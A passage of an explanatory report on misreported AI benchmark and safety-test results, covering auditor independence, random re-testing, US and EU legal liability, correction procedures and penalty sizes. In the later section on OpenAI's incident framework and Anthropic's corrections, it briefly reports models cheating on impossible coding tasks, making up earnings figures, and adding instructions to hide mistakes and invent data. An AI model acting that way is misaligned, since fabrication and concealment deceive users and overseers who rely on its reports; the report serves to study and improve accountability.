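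The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the plants in the treatment group and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors, and the researchers measured pollution in both groups.

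Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, when 59% did. They therefore missed at least 88% of the violations. Suspiciously many of their readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations, which would move a plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd.

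The trial is strong evidence that auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. The researchers made several changes at once, so the trial can't show which helped most. That matters for AI because METR and Transluce already refuse payment, but AI companies still choose their evaluators and control their access. Refusing payment has already fixed part of the problem if the fee caused most of the misreporting in Gujarat, but very little of it if the main cause was companies choosing their auditors.

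A plant's pollution is also easier to audit than an AI company's claims about its models. A second inspector can measure the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Re-running a benchmark is fairly similar, but nobody has an instrument that measures whether a model would deceive its developer. Gujarat had many auditors to assign, while only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. The plants also faced a regulator that could penalise them, whereas a more honest report on a score published at a model's launch would not by itself force a company to change anything.

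The improvement might also be smaller in AI. Auditing in Gujarat was largely corrupt before the trial, whereas Epoch AI found no significant difference between its own GPQA Diamond scores and the scores developers published.

Random re-testing of launch scores is the idea that carries over best. Suppose an independent body re-runs five of the forty scores in every launch table, chosen at random, and a company has substantially inflated four. The body has a 43% chance of testing at least one inflated score. If the company does the same at three launches, the chance rises to 81%. The company can't prepare for the check if it doesn't know which scores the body will choose, and the body would need much less access than METR has at Anthropic.

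### Why accuracy can pay

Commercial pressure can also discourage inflated scores. A large customer may not buy again if a model does far worse on the customer's own work than the scores published at launch suggested. Competitors have the skill to re-run a test and a reason to publicise a failure. For example, some of the researchers who exposed private testing on LMArena worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta. Competitors may exaggerate what they find, but they do make large false claims risky.

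A good reputation is worth more to a company that plans far ahead. Suppose an inflated score brings in $30 million now, but there is a 50% chance that someone exposes it, which would cost the company $12 million in every later year. The expected loss is $18 million over three years and $60 million over ten, so inflating the score is profitable over the shorter period but not the longer one. Executives who plan to sell shares to the public next year may care more about the shorter period.

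Customers are also unlikely to catch misreported results from tests of dangerous abilities. A buyer who finds that a model writes bad code will complain, but has little reason to check whether the model is better at hacking than the developer reported.

Insiders also have the advantage of understanding the systems best. They know which logs exist and why someone changed a setting, while an outsider with six days may not know what to ask for. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Outsiders who misunderstand an evaluation harness could accuse a careful team of inflating its score.

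Insiders should therefore collect the records and explain the code. But their expertise doesn't justify letting the company choose the investigators, set the period they can examine, or decide which employees' statements they can publish.

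## What can the law do about a false evaluation claim?

A court or regulator can demand the logs and messages that a company withholds from its invited evaluators, but only if a false score may have broken a law. General laws on advertising and the sale of shares are the most likely to cover an ordinary benchmark score. California, New York and the European Union also have newer AI statutes, but these mostly cover statements about catastrophic risk or information that companies give to regulators.

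A developer can break some of these laws without meaning to deceive anyone. Advertising law, for example, can apply to a company that had too little evidence for its claim. The federal research-misconduct rule, however, excludes negligence.

### Advertising and the reasonable-basis rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decision. The agency doesn't have to prove intent.

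Advertisers must also have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they publish it, according to a policy statement from the FTC (1984). How much evidence they need depends on factors including the harm a false claim could do, the cost of the evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. An advertiser that claims a particular kind of support, for example with the words "tests prove", must have at least that support.

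A benchmark score is an objective claim, and publishing one implies that somebody ran a valid test. A developer that publishes a guess of 71% has therefore broken the rule, even if a later test gives exactly 71%. The FTC may decide the case isn't worth pursuing, but the developer is still liable.

The FTC applied the rule to an AI accuracy figure in its case against Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for telling human writing from AI writing. Workado's website claimed 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had not built or tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT.

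The 98.3% that Workado advertised came from the students' own test on academic text, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain writing. On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. The students had published these results alongside the 98.3% figure, so Workado could have found them.

The 53% figure measures only how often the tool recognized AI-written marketing text. The FTC compared that performance to a coin toss, but a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of all human writing. If the 53.2% and the overall accuracy of 74.5% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human ones. It is therefore fairer to compare the advertised 98.3% with 74.5%, and the advertised figure is still almost 24 percentage points too high.

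The FTC alleged that Workado's accuracy figure was wrong or misleading, or that Workado lacked adequate evidence for it when it published the claim. It did not allege that Workado meant to deceive anyone. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegation. The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the approval to 28 August 2025.

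The order lets Workado advertise the accuracy of its AI detectors only if it already has competent and reliable evidence. The company must keep that evidence and post a description of it within a day of making a claim, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). It must also email eligible customers about the settlement. The order generally lasts 20 years, but the analysis lists no fine or refund among the order's terms.

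The FTC can usually do little about a first offence. It can seek civil penalties if the company knew its conduct was unlawful and the agency had already condemned the same conduct in a written decision. Older contested cases count as such decisions, but settlements like Workado's don't. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* lists several of these cases, against companies that made objective claims without a reasonable basis. The FTC can send this notice to an AI developer, which would then struggle to claim it didn't know the rule. Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation, which also applies to breaches of an existing order.

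Customers can't sue under the FTC's statute. A competitor can sue over false advertising under another federal law, the Lanham Act, without proving intent, but it generally has to prove that the claim is false or misleading, not just poorly supported. Rival AI companies are better placed than most to prove this because they can re-run the test.

### Pieces Technologies and a very small error rate

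States have their own consumer laws. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000.

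Texas called Pieces' stated hallucination rate "likely inaccurate" and alleged that it may have violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated the rate accurately. The settlement contains no admission, so it doesn't establish that the rate was wrong.

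To support a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, because finding none in n summaries gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, which was enough, but checking 300,000 would take a clinician 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A company could use software for most of the checking, but the measured rate would then depend on how many errors the software misses and on what the company counts as severe.

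Under its settlement with Texas, Pieces must either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them. The agreement runs for five years, but Pieces says it can ask Texas to end it after one year. The Act allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024).

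### When investors rely on the score

A false score can also mislead people who buy shares. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, bans untrue statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. It also bans half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because they leave something out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

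Investors who sue under this rule must prove scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. Negligence isn't enough. They must also show that the false statement caused their loss.

Scienter is especially hard to prove at the start of a case. The complaint must contain facts that support a strong inference of intent or recklessness, but investors usually can't demand the company's internal records, including the messages and logs most likely to show what people there knew, until a judge has accepted the complaint. In January 2026 a Texas judge found that investors had adequately alleged two false statements by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, but dismissed the case for lack of scienter, according to A&O Shearman's *Western District Of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company*. Three months later a federal judge in New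 Jersey dismissed a suit over a data engineering company's claims about its AI because the complaint failed on falsity, scienter and the cause of the loss, according to *Judge* (Mealey's, 2026).

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has two advantages over private investors. It can demand documents before it sues, and it can win some charges over the offer or sale of securities by proving only negligence. It can also seek fines and repayment of gains.

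The strictest rule applies when a company sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can recover losses from a company without proving it was at fault if its registration statement, the legal document for the sale, contained a materially false statement. Directors and banks involved in the sale can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The rule could soon matter more for AI scores because both OpenAI and Anthropic are heading towards public share sales. If either company puts a false benchmark score in its registration statement, it could be liable even if it made an honest mistake.

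So far, few investors have sued over test results. *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), a review by the consultancy Charles River Associates, found 87 class actions filed between 2021 and March 2026 over AI-related statements. Only seven alleged that a company had misrepresented the methods or results of a test. In one, investors allege that the public version of an outside report on Evolv's technology differed from the private version, and that Evolv hid its role in shaping the public one. Most of the 87 cases concerned demand for AI products or the revenue they would bring in. Suits over test results may be rare partly because many leading AI developers have no publicly traded shares, and so no share price to fall when a score proves false.

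The clearest recent case of faked AI results ended in a prison sentence. Kubient, an advertising technology company, sold an AI tool called KAI that was supposed to detect digital advertising fraud. Its former chief executive, Paul Roberts, pleaded guilty to securities fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York states in *Former CEO Of Kubient, Inc. Sentenced To Prison* that Roberts had employees produce KAI reports from invented metrics, with no underlying data. He used the reports to deceive auditors and also misrepresented KAI's effectiveness in SEC filings. In March 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day.

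This was plainly falsification, but the prosecutors didn't have to rely on it alone. Roberts had also faked $1.3 million of revenue, more than 94% of the 2020 revenue Kubient reported when it went public. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2024) alleges that he cited this revenue as proof that KAI was a success. A developer that inflated one benchmark score would leave much less evidence.

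### Is a score a fact or just promotion?

Companies often defend a statement as "puffery", meaning promotion too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) discusses three rulings that show how courts apply this and related defences in AI cases.

The first concerned Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car unit. In March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan dismissed claims over phrases such as "fully driverless", but found that investors had adequately alleged that statements claiming the cars had reached "Level 4 autonomy" were false. Level 4 is a defined engineering category, and the judge couldn't tell at that stage whether the cars met its criteria, so the ruling didn't establish that the statements were false. A benchmark score is closer to "Level 4" than to "fully driverless", because someone can check it against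 a published method.

In August 2025, a California judge dismissed a suit by investors against the software company GitLab, partly because the company had used phrases such as "we believe" when describing its AI. The investors' witnesses had also failed to name any feature that underperformed. Writing "we believe our model scores 84%" probably wouldn't protect a developer that reported a false score, because the number can still be checked. The same phrase could much more easily protect a boast such as "we believe this is the best coding model in the world".

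The third case was against Tesla, over statements about its driving technology. In December 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, partly because Tesla had warned investors that the technology was highly complex and still developing. The court thought these warnings weakened the inference that Tesla had missed its timelines through fraud. This defence should be weaker for a benchmark score. Complexity is a good reason for a forecast such as a timeline to be wrong, but a score describes a test that has already happened.

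Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes between companies and their investors, has also limited the puffery defence. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026), the court's ruling means that someone who attracts investment by presenting an AI system as a working product could be liable for fraud if it doesn't work. An investor in a private AI start-up could bring this kind of claim even if the start-up never sells shares to the public.

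### The AI statutes mostly cover safety

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their most advanced models, or about how they manage that risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers also may not misrepresent whether they follow their own published safety rules.

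The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is unrelated to these risks. A false result from a test of biological weapons knowledge could easily concern catastrophic risk if the developer used it to argue that a model was safe. A false score on a hacking benchmark is a less clear case, and much would depend on what the developer said the score showed.

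Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. It applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The start-up behind Reflection 70B would have been far too small for the penalty to apply.

SB 53 exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The developer must meet both conditions. A team that honestly believed its bioweapons test results but had skipped an obvious check could meet the first and fail the second, so the statute can cover negligence as well as lies. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exception, a late concession, among the amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

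New York's RAISE Act, which will apply from 1 January 2027, has the same ban on false statements and the same exception (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. Both limits were ten times as high before legislators amended the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and the Act creates no right for private parties to sue.

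The EU AI Act's rules on false information, by contrast, cover what companies tell regulators. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models for intentionally or negligently answering its formal requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. Article 99 sets a lower maximum, generally 1% or €7.5 million, for misleading national authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems.

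A false score in a launch post doesn't trigger these fines, because the post isn't an answer to a regulator. But developers of the most powerful models must keep technical documents that include evaluation results, and the Commission can ask to see them. A company that repeats the false score there could face a large fine. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million.

### One contaminated score, three states of mind

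Suppose a private American company called Rowan sells access to an AI model. Its launch post reports a score of 84% on a coding benchmark. Many of the test questions were in the training data, and the model would have scored 76% without them. Rowan repeats the 84% in a presentation to investors, who then buy shares. Neither the post nor the presentation mentions contamination.

Rowan's lawyers would have a poor defence if they argued that the 84% is true because the model got 84% of the questions right. Most readers would take a benchmark score to mean that the model had solved problems it had not seen before, and both advertising and securities law cover statements that mislead by omission.

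What Rowan knew affects the outcome much more. In the first version of the case, an engineer finds the leaked questions a week before launch and the head of research reads the engineer's report. In the second, nobody looks for leaks, although a routine overlap screen would have found them. In the third, Rowan makes every check a competent developer would make, but they miss the questions because a data supplier had reworded and translated them.

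| Route | Rowan knew | Rowan should have known | Rowan could not have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC advertising case | Succeeds | Succeeds, because Rowan lacked a reasonable basis | The charge of missing evidence fails; a charge of misleading customers is possible but unlikely |
| Investors' fraud suit | Succeeds if they can show knowledge, reliance and a resulting loss | Fails, unless someone ignored a warning | Fails |
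| SEC negligence charge | Succeeds if the score helped sell shares | Succeeds on the same condition | Fails |
| Section 11 suit | Not available unless the score is in a registration statement; if it is, succeeds | The same | The same, since the company's fault is irrelevant |
| SB 53 and, from 2027, the RAISE Act | Fails, because a coding score is not a statement about catastrophic risk | Fails | Fails |
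| EU fine for misleading the Commission | Only if Rowan repeats the score in reply to a formal request | The same | Fails |

The second version is probably the most common, and Workado closely matches it. The FTC would have a good case without reading any messages, since Rowan would have to produce its evidence and would have no overlap screen to show. But the likely result is an order to stop making the claim and to have better evidence for future claims. Customers who paid for a model that was 8 points worse than advertised might get nothing from the FTC's case.

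In the third version, if Rowan left the 84% on its website after someone told it about the leak, it would be in the same position as the company that knew from the start. The investors' claims would depend partly on when they bought their shares, because someone who bought before the discovery couldn't blame Rowan for hiding what it didn't yet know.

Any of these cases could still fail if the error was not material. An 8-point error that moves Rowan from fourth place to first would probably matter to a buyer. If the leak had added only half a point, a court could reasonably conclude that it affected no one's decision.

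The results would differ if Rowan were a large developer and the false figure came from a safety test. Suppose a faulty harness made the model look incapable of helping with a biological weapon, and Rowan cited that result as evidence of low catastrophic risk. SB 53 would then apply. Rowan would be liable in the first two versions but exempt in the third, where its statement would have been both honest and reasonable.

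### Employees who report a false result

The engineer who found Rowan's leak may be the only person who can show that the company knew. Investors especially need such a witness because they must show signs of scienter before they can see internal records.

SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, when they report a violation of the statute or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If the company punishes an employee, the employee has to show only that the report probably contributed. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give whoever made the report monthly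 updates on the investigation.

This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs coding benchmarks would usually not qualify. Contractors don't qualify either, because legislators removed them from the bill. These limits exclude many people who work on evaluations, including freelance experts who write test questions.

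The engineer would have to rely on an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects employees who tell a government agency or a superior about something they reasonably believe to be illegal. The engineer should therefore report possible false advertising or securities fraud, not just a breach of good scientific practice. Neither law clearly protects an employee who goes straight to a journalist or posts the evidence online.

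The SEC offers a stronger incentive by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Federal law also protects them from retaliation if they report to the SEC. Employees of private companies can use this programme too if the false score may have misled investors. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York will have to rely on other laws.

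### Would liability make developers publish less?

Developers can point out that they publish most benchmark scores voluntarily. If each score has a 1% chance of containing an error serious enough for a lawsuit, a company that publishes forty scores has about a 33% chance of at least one such error, while a company that publishes ten has less than a 10% chance. A cautious lawyer would advise publishing ten, or replacing the numbers with a general boast that a court would treat as puffery.

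The law already shows signs of rewarding vagueness. In the Cruise case, the court let an allegation about a precise technical statement proceed but dismissed one about a loose statement with almost the same meaning. GitLab benefited from saying "we believe". Pao and colleagues expect companies to move towards "broader, less precise descriptions" and call this trend unfortunate. All three are lawyers at Cooley, which advises technology companies, but their prediction follows naturally from the rulings.

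The objection is weaker for safety claims. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, so they can't avoid liability by saying nothing. In an online discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant argued that the penalty for false statements does more good than harm as long as developers must also provide enough detail. It is uncertain whether the statute ensures this, since a summary can satisfy a legal requirement while telling readers very little.

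For ordinary scores, the reasonable-basis rule gives developers a better option than silence. The evidence a company needs depends on what it claims, so it can publish a weak result if it describes the result as weak. In the second version of the case, Rowan could have disclosed that it had not checked the training data for leaked questions and let buyers decide how much weight to give the 84%. The company would have lost some publicity, but it had no right to publicity gained by hiding the problem.

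The objection does count against making developers pay for every wrong number regardless of fault. Such a rule would hurt open developers most, because their errors are the easiest to find. Section 11 imposes liability without fault, but only for a document a company uses to raise money from the public. If the rule for launch posts required adequate evidence and excused reasonable mistakes, careful developers would have little reason to withhold their results.

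## What should happen once a misreported result is found?

A regulator may take years to decide whether reporting a false score broke the law, but readers need the right score immediately. A developer should therefore start correcting a result before anyone has decided who was at fault.

### The steps of a correction

Take the company that announced a score of 83% on a coding benchmark instead of 71% because its grading program counted blank answers as correct. An engineer there finds the bug a month after launch.

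The company should first preserve the records, before it issues any public notice or repairs the grader. These include the model's answers, the run logs, the messages about the launch and the faulty version of the grader. A notice would warn anyone with a reason to delete something, and a repair can overwrite the evidence of when the bug appeared.

Next, the company should add a note beside the 83% saying that it is under review, preferably the same day. It can do this before it knows the cause or the correct score. If the 83% turns out to be right, the company can remove the note and will have lost little.

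To find the cause, the company should grade the saved answers again with the repaired grader. Running the model again would mix the effect of the bug with random variation between runs. If the saved answers now score 71%, the bug explains the whole 12-point gap. If they score 76% but outside testers get 71%, there may be a second fault.

The company should then look for the same bug in every other test that used the grader, including tests of older models. Safety tests are the most urgent. In a test of whether a model helps with weapons, the grader might count blank answers as refusals and make the model look safer than it is.

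The company also has to recalculate the scores of every other model in the comparison. Suppose the launch table listed the company's model at 83% and a rival at 78%, both scored with the same grader, and the correct scores are 71% and 73%. If the company corrects only its own score, its model will appear to be 7 points behind when it is really 2 points behind.

Scores for older models can also change when nothing was misreported. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant*, the system card for a chat model, states that the figures for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch. This is reasonable, but a developer that corrects an error in such a table should label the correction, because otherwise readers will take it for an ordinary update.

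The company should publish the old and new numbers together, with the date and the reason for the change. In February 2026, Anthropic recorded in the changelog of its Claude Opus 4.6 system card that a score on the MMMU-Pro benchmark had changed from 70.7% to 70.6%. It gave no reason, which is fine for such a small change. IQuestLab's project page, by contrast, gives only the corrected score for its coding model.

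Finally, the company should notify the people who relied on the old score, such as customers, regulators, journalists and the operators of leaderboards that copied it. Few of them will look at the launch page again. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest or does the system card*, questions a figure published by Anthropic and argues that accuracy matters because investors and safety researchers use such findings in their decisions, and because future AI models may learn a wrong figure from their training data.

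### A quick withdrawal and a slow correction

In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts over a sign error. They were part of a release of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI announced the withdrawal and the reason in the same public repository, as Retraction Watch reported.

OpenAI did several of the steps well. It acted within a day, named the cause and traced the error from one paper to the two that depended on it. Tracing an error is easier in mathematics than in AI evaluation because a mathematics paper normally cites the earlier results it uses. A launch table doesn't show which scores came from the same grader, so the developer has to keep that record.

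The withdrawal is not evidence that the other 719 manuscripts are sound. The figure of three out of 722 (0.4%) includes only the errors that came to light on the first day.

Anthropic took much longer to correct its results from a safety test. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published on 22 May 2025, contained wrong numbers for "Claude Code Impossible Tasks". This test gives a model coding tasks that it can't honestly complete, to see whether it cheats. Anthropic published the correct numbers on 5 August in the *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum*, which accompanied a newer model. It did not fix the original card until 2 September, four weeks after the addendum and 103 days after the card was published.

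To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the delay in a dated changelog at the front of the card, where new readers will see it. But the entry doesn't give the numbers or the cause, and refers readers to a footnote.

Replacing a score is harder than withdrawing a paper, because someone has to work out the new number. That can justify a delay in publishing the new score, but not in flagging the old one. In this case, Anthropic had the right numbers by 5 August at the latest and could have put them in the original card that day.

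A correction can matter even if no score changes. Six days after publishing the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". A reader of the original description could have unfairly compared the model's score with that of a model limited to a million tokens.

### What reporting standards add

The LessWrong writer had noticed a chart in which Claude Mythos Preview had the highest "dishonesty rate" of the models shown, at 80.0%, and suspected that the system card was wrong. The writer thanked Anthropic for its past corrections and asked for an investigation. But a company has no obligation to read or answer a forum post.

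After reviewing 68 papers on how developers report evaluations, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) recommend in *EvalCards* that each evaluation report come with a procedure for challenging its claims. The developer would provide a form, name the team responsible for replying, and publish its criteria for reviewing challenges and deadlines for answering them. If a challenge proved right, the developer would correct the result or test further.

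The deadlines are probably the most useful part, because outsiders can see when a company misses one. So far this is only a recommendation. Dhar and colleagues' sample cards for two open models, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, have sections for benchmarks, safety tests and outside assessments, but none for challenges.

A separate project with a similar name, Evaluation Cards, could help find other affected scores. Reuel and colleagues trace each score to the exact set of questions and the scoring rule behind it. For example, they trace a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" to MATH-500, one version of that benchmark. If someone finds a fault in MATH-500, a user of the database can find the scores that need correcting and leave the others alone.

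But the database can include only what testers publish. Where developers and outsiders both reported the same kind of result, the outsiders disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers disclosed none.

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed at the time.

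For eight of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one report met the criterion in full. For another eight, at least one report met it in part, and no report met the remaining seven. No report included a sample question, described in full how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. Reports often met far fewer criteria for an individual test than the combined total. The Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any one test, including those it met only in part, while the highest counts for o3 and Opus 4 were 11 of 20 and 11 of 23. Two analysts judged most tests separately, and the companies could object before the results were final, but some of the judgements were subjective.

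A correction procedure should cover misleading comparisons as well as wrong numbers. For example, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of whether a model can solve problems in virology experiments, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later used a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's figures were wrong, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when the o3 report came out. But a reader of that report could easily have concluded that a potentially dangerous ability had not improved.

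Ganhotra's rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail" would give outsiders the information they need to correct a score themselves. The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark, which tasks they removed, which requirements the grading program checked that were not in the model's instructions, and how much uncertainty remained.

SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, shows why these details matter. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation in July after finding that about 30% of its public tasks were broken. By then the best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. Ganhotra reports that OpenAI published the finding but not the list of broken tasks, so outsiders couldn't remove them and recalculate the scores.

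The leading model could have solved anywhere from about 72% of the sound tasks, if it passed every broken one, to all of them, if it passed only a third of the broken ones. A list of the broken tasks, with the model's result on each task, would have given the exact figure.

### Does OpenAI's incident framework cover wrong scores?

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure for disclosing model misbehaviour that OpenAI adopted on 16 September 2026. Any employee can flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams, which put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, generally complex cases involving other organisations, take longer. OpenAI may issue an early notice while it investigates. Employees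 who think it is wrongly withholding a case can appeal to senior leadership.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* would be a good basis for correcting scores, but misreported results mostly seem to fall outside it because it is about the behaviour of models. OpenAI uses "misalignment" for cases where AI systems fail to follow human values and safety goals (Constantin, 2026, *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). The first six reports all concern unreleased research models or training runs. In one, a model couldn't find some earnings figures and made them up. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions during training to hide mistakes and invent missing data.

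The framework would probably apply if a model invented a benchmark score and OpenAI published it, but probably not if an employee invented the score or chose the best of 27 runs without disclosing it. Readers would be just as badly misled in either case. OpenAI could fix this by letting employees flag doubtful evaluation results through the same process, with the same deadlines. The early notice would serve as the flag beside the published score.

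The deadlines for publishing a case also don't help until someone finds it. OpenAI writes that it observed the six behaviours in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about 11 months before the disclosure. Both can be true if OpenAI took months to notice what its models had done. Employees can appeal to senior leadership, but those leaders have a strong commercial interest in the outcome.

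Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that no industry-wide framework has explicit disclosure standards and that OpenAI was acting voluntarily. OpenAI can therefore change the rules or miss a deadline without penalty.

### Matching the response to the fault

Any response beyond correcting the result should depend on what the developer knew, whether it has made the same mistake before, and what it did after learning of the error.

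| Response | Who can impose it | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The developer, or a leaderboard that displays the score | Every misreported result | Does little to deter the next one |
| Outside audit of other results | The company's board, a court or a regulator | Repeated errors, or one the developer can't explain | The auditor needs time and access |
| Exclusion from a leaderboard | The leaderboard's operator | Deliberate rule-breaking, or refusal to correct a score | Readers lose information about the model |
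| Loss of post | The employer | Falsification by that person, or suppression of a warning | The company may dismiss a scapegoat |
| Fine | A court or regulator | Falsification, concealment, or serious negligence | Shareholders may pay instead of the people at fault |

An audit makes sense when one error casts doubt on other results. If a company can't find out why its score was 12 points too high, nobody can tell which other scores have the same problem. If it has traced the error to a bug and re-graded everything the bug affected, an audit would add little.

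A leaderboard's operator should not exclude a model just because its developer made an honest mistake, since a corrected score is more useful to readers. Exclusion is more useful against a developer that refuses to correct a score or allow a new test. It should end when the developer does both, which gives the developer a reason to cooperate. If a developer falsified a result, the operator could also refuse its new models for a fixed period. Six months would be a serious penalty, because a model can be out of date within a year.

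An employer should establish what someone knew and did before dismissing them. A manager who ignored a written warning may deserve to lose their job even if someone else wrote the faulty code. An engineer who introduced the fault by accident usually doesn't, and is often the best person to fix it.

### How large would a penalty have to be?

A $100 million penalty is too small to deter a company that can gain $50 million by knowingly overstating a score and has a one-in-five chance of being caught. The average loss exceeds the gain only if being caught costs the company more than $250 million ($50 million divided by one-fifth), including repaid gains and lost customers as well as fines.

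| Chance of exposure | Loss needed to cancel a $50 million gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion |
| 20% | $250 million |
| 50% | $100 million |
| 90% | about $56 million |

Few available penalties are near this large. Under California's cap of $1 million per violation, a court would have to count more than 250 violations to deter this company by fines alone. A start-up with $30 million in the bank couldn't pay $250 million anyway, and its founders might reason that the company would go bankrupt whether the fine was $50 million or $500 million.

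Very large fines also make regulators' mistakes more costly. If a regulator wrongly fined one in a hundred honest launches $250 million, honest developers would pay an average of $2.5 million per launch. Some would respond by publishing fewer scores.

Raising the chance of exposure is usually better than raising the penalty. If an independent tester re-ran the headline score of every major launch and caught 90% of large overstatements, a loss of about $56 million would be enough to deter lying. Testing a single launch might cost thousands or hundreds of thousands of dollars, far less than the gain from lying. Criminologists have generally found that people respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment. Most of that research is about individuals committing ordinary crimes, but a company that expects a re-test soon also has a reason to be careful.

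This arithmetic applies to deliberate overstatement. A company that made an honest mistake never weighed the gain against the risk, so a $250 million penalty could only have led it to spend more on checks. To deter negligence, the penalty needs to exceed what the company saved by skipping a reasonable check, divided by the chance of exposure. If the check would have cost $1 million and the chance of exposure is one in five, a penalty above $5 million is enough.

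### Should developers that report themselves pay less?

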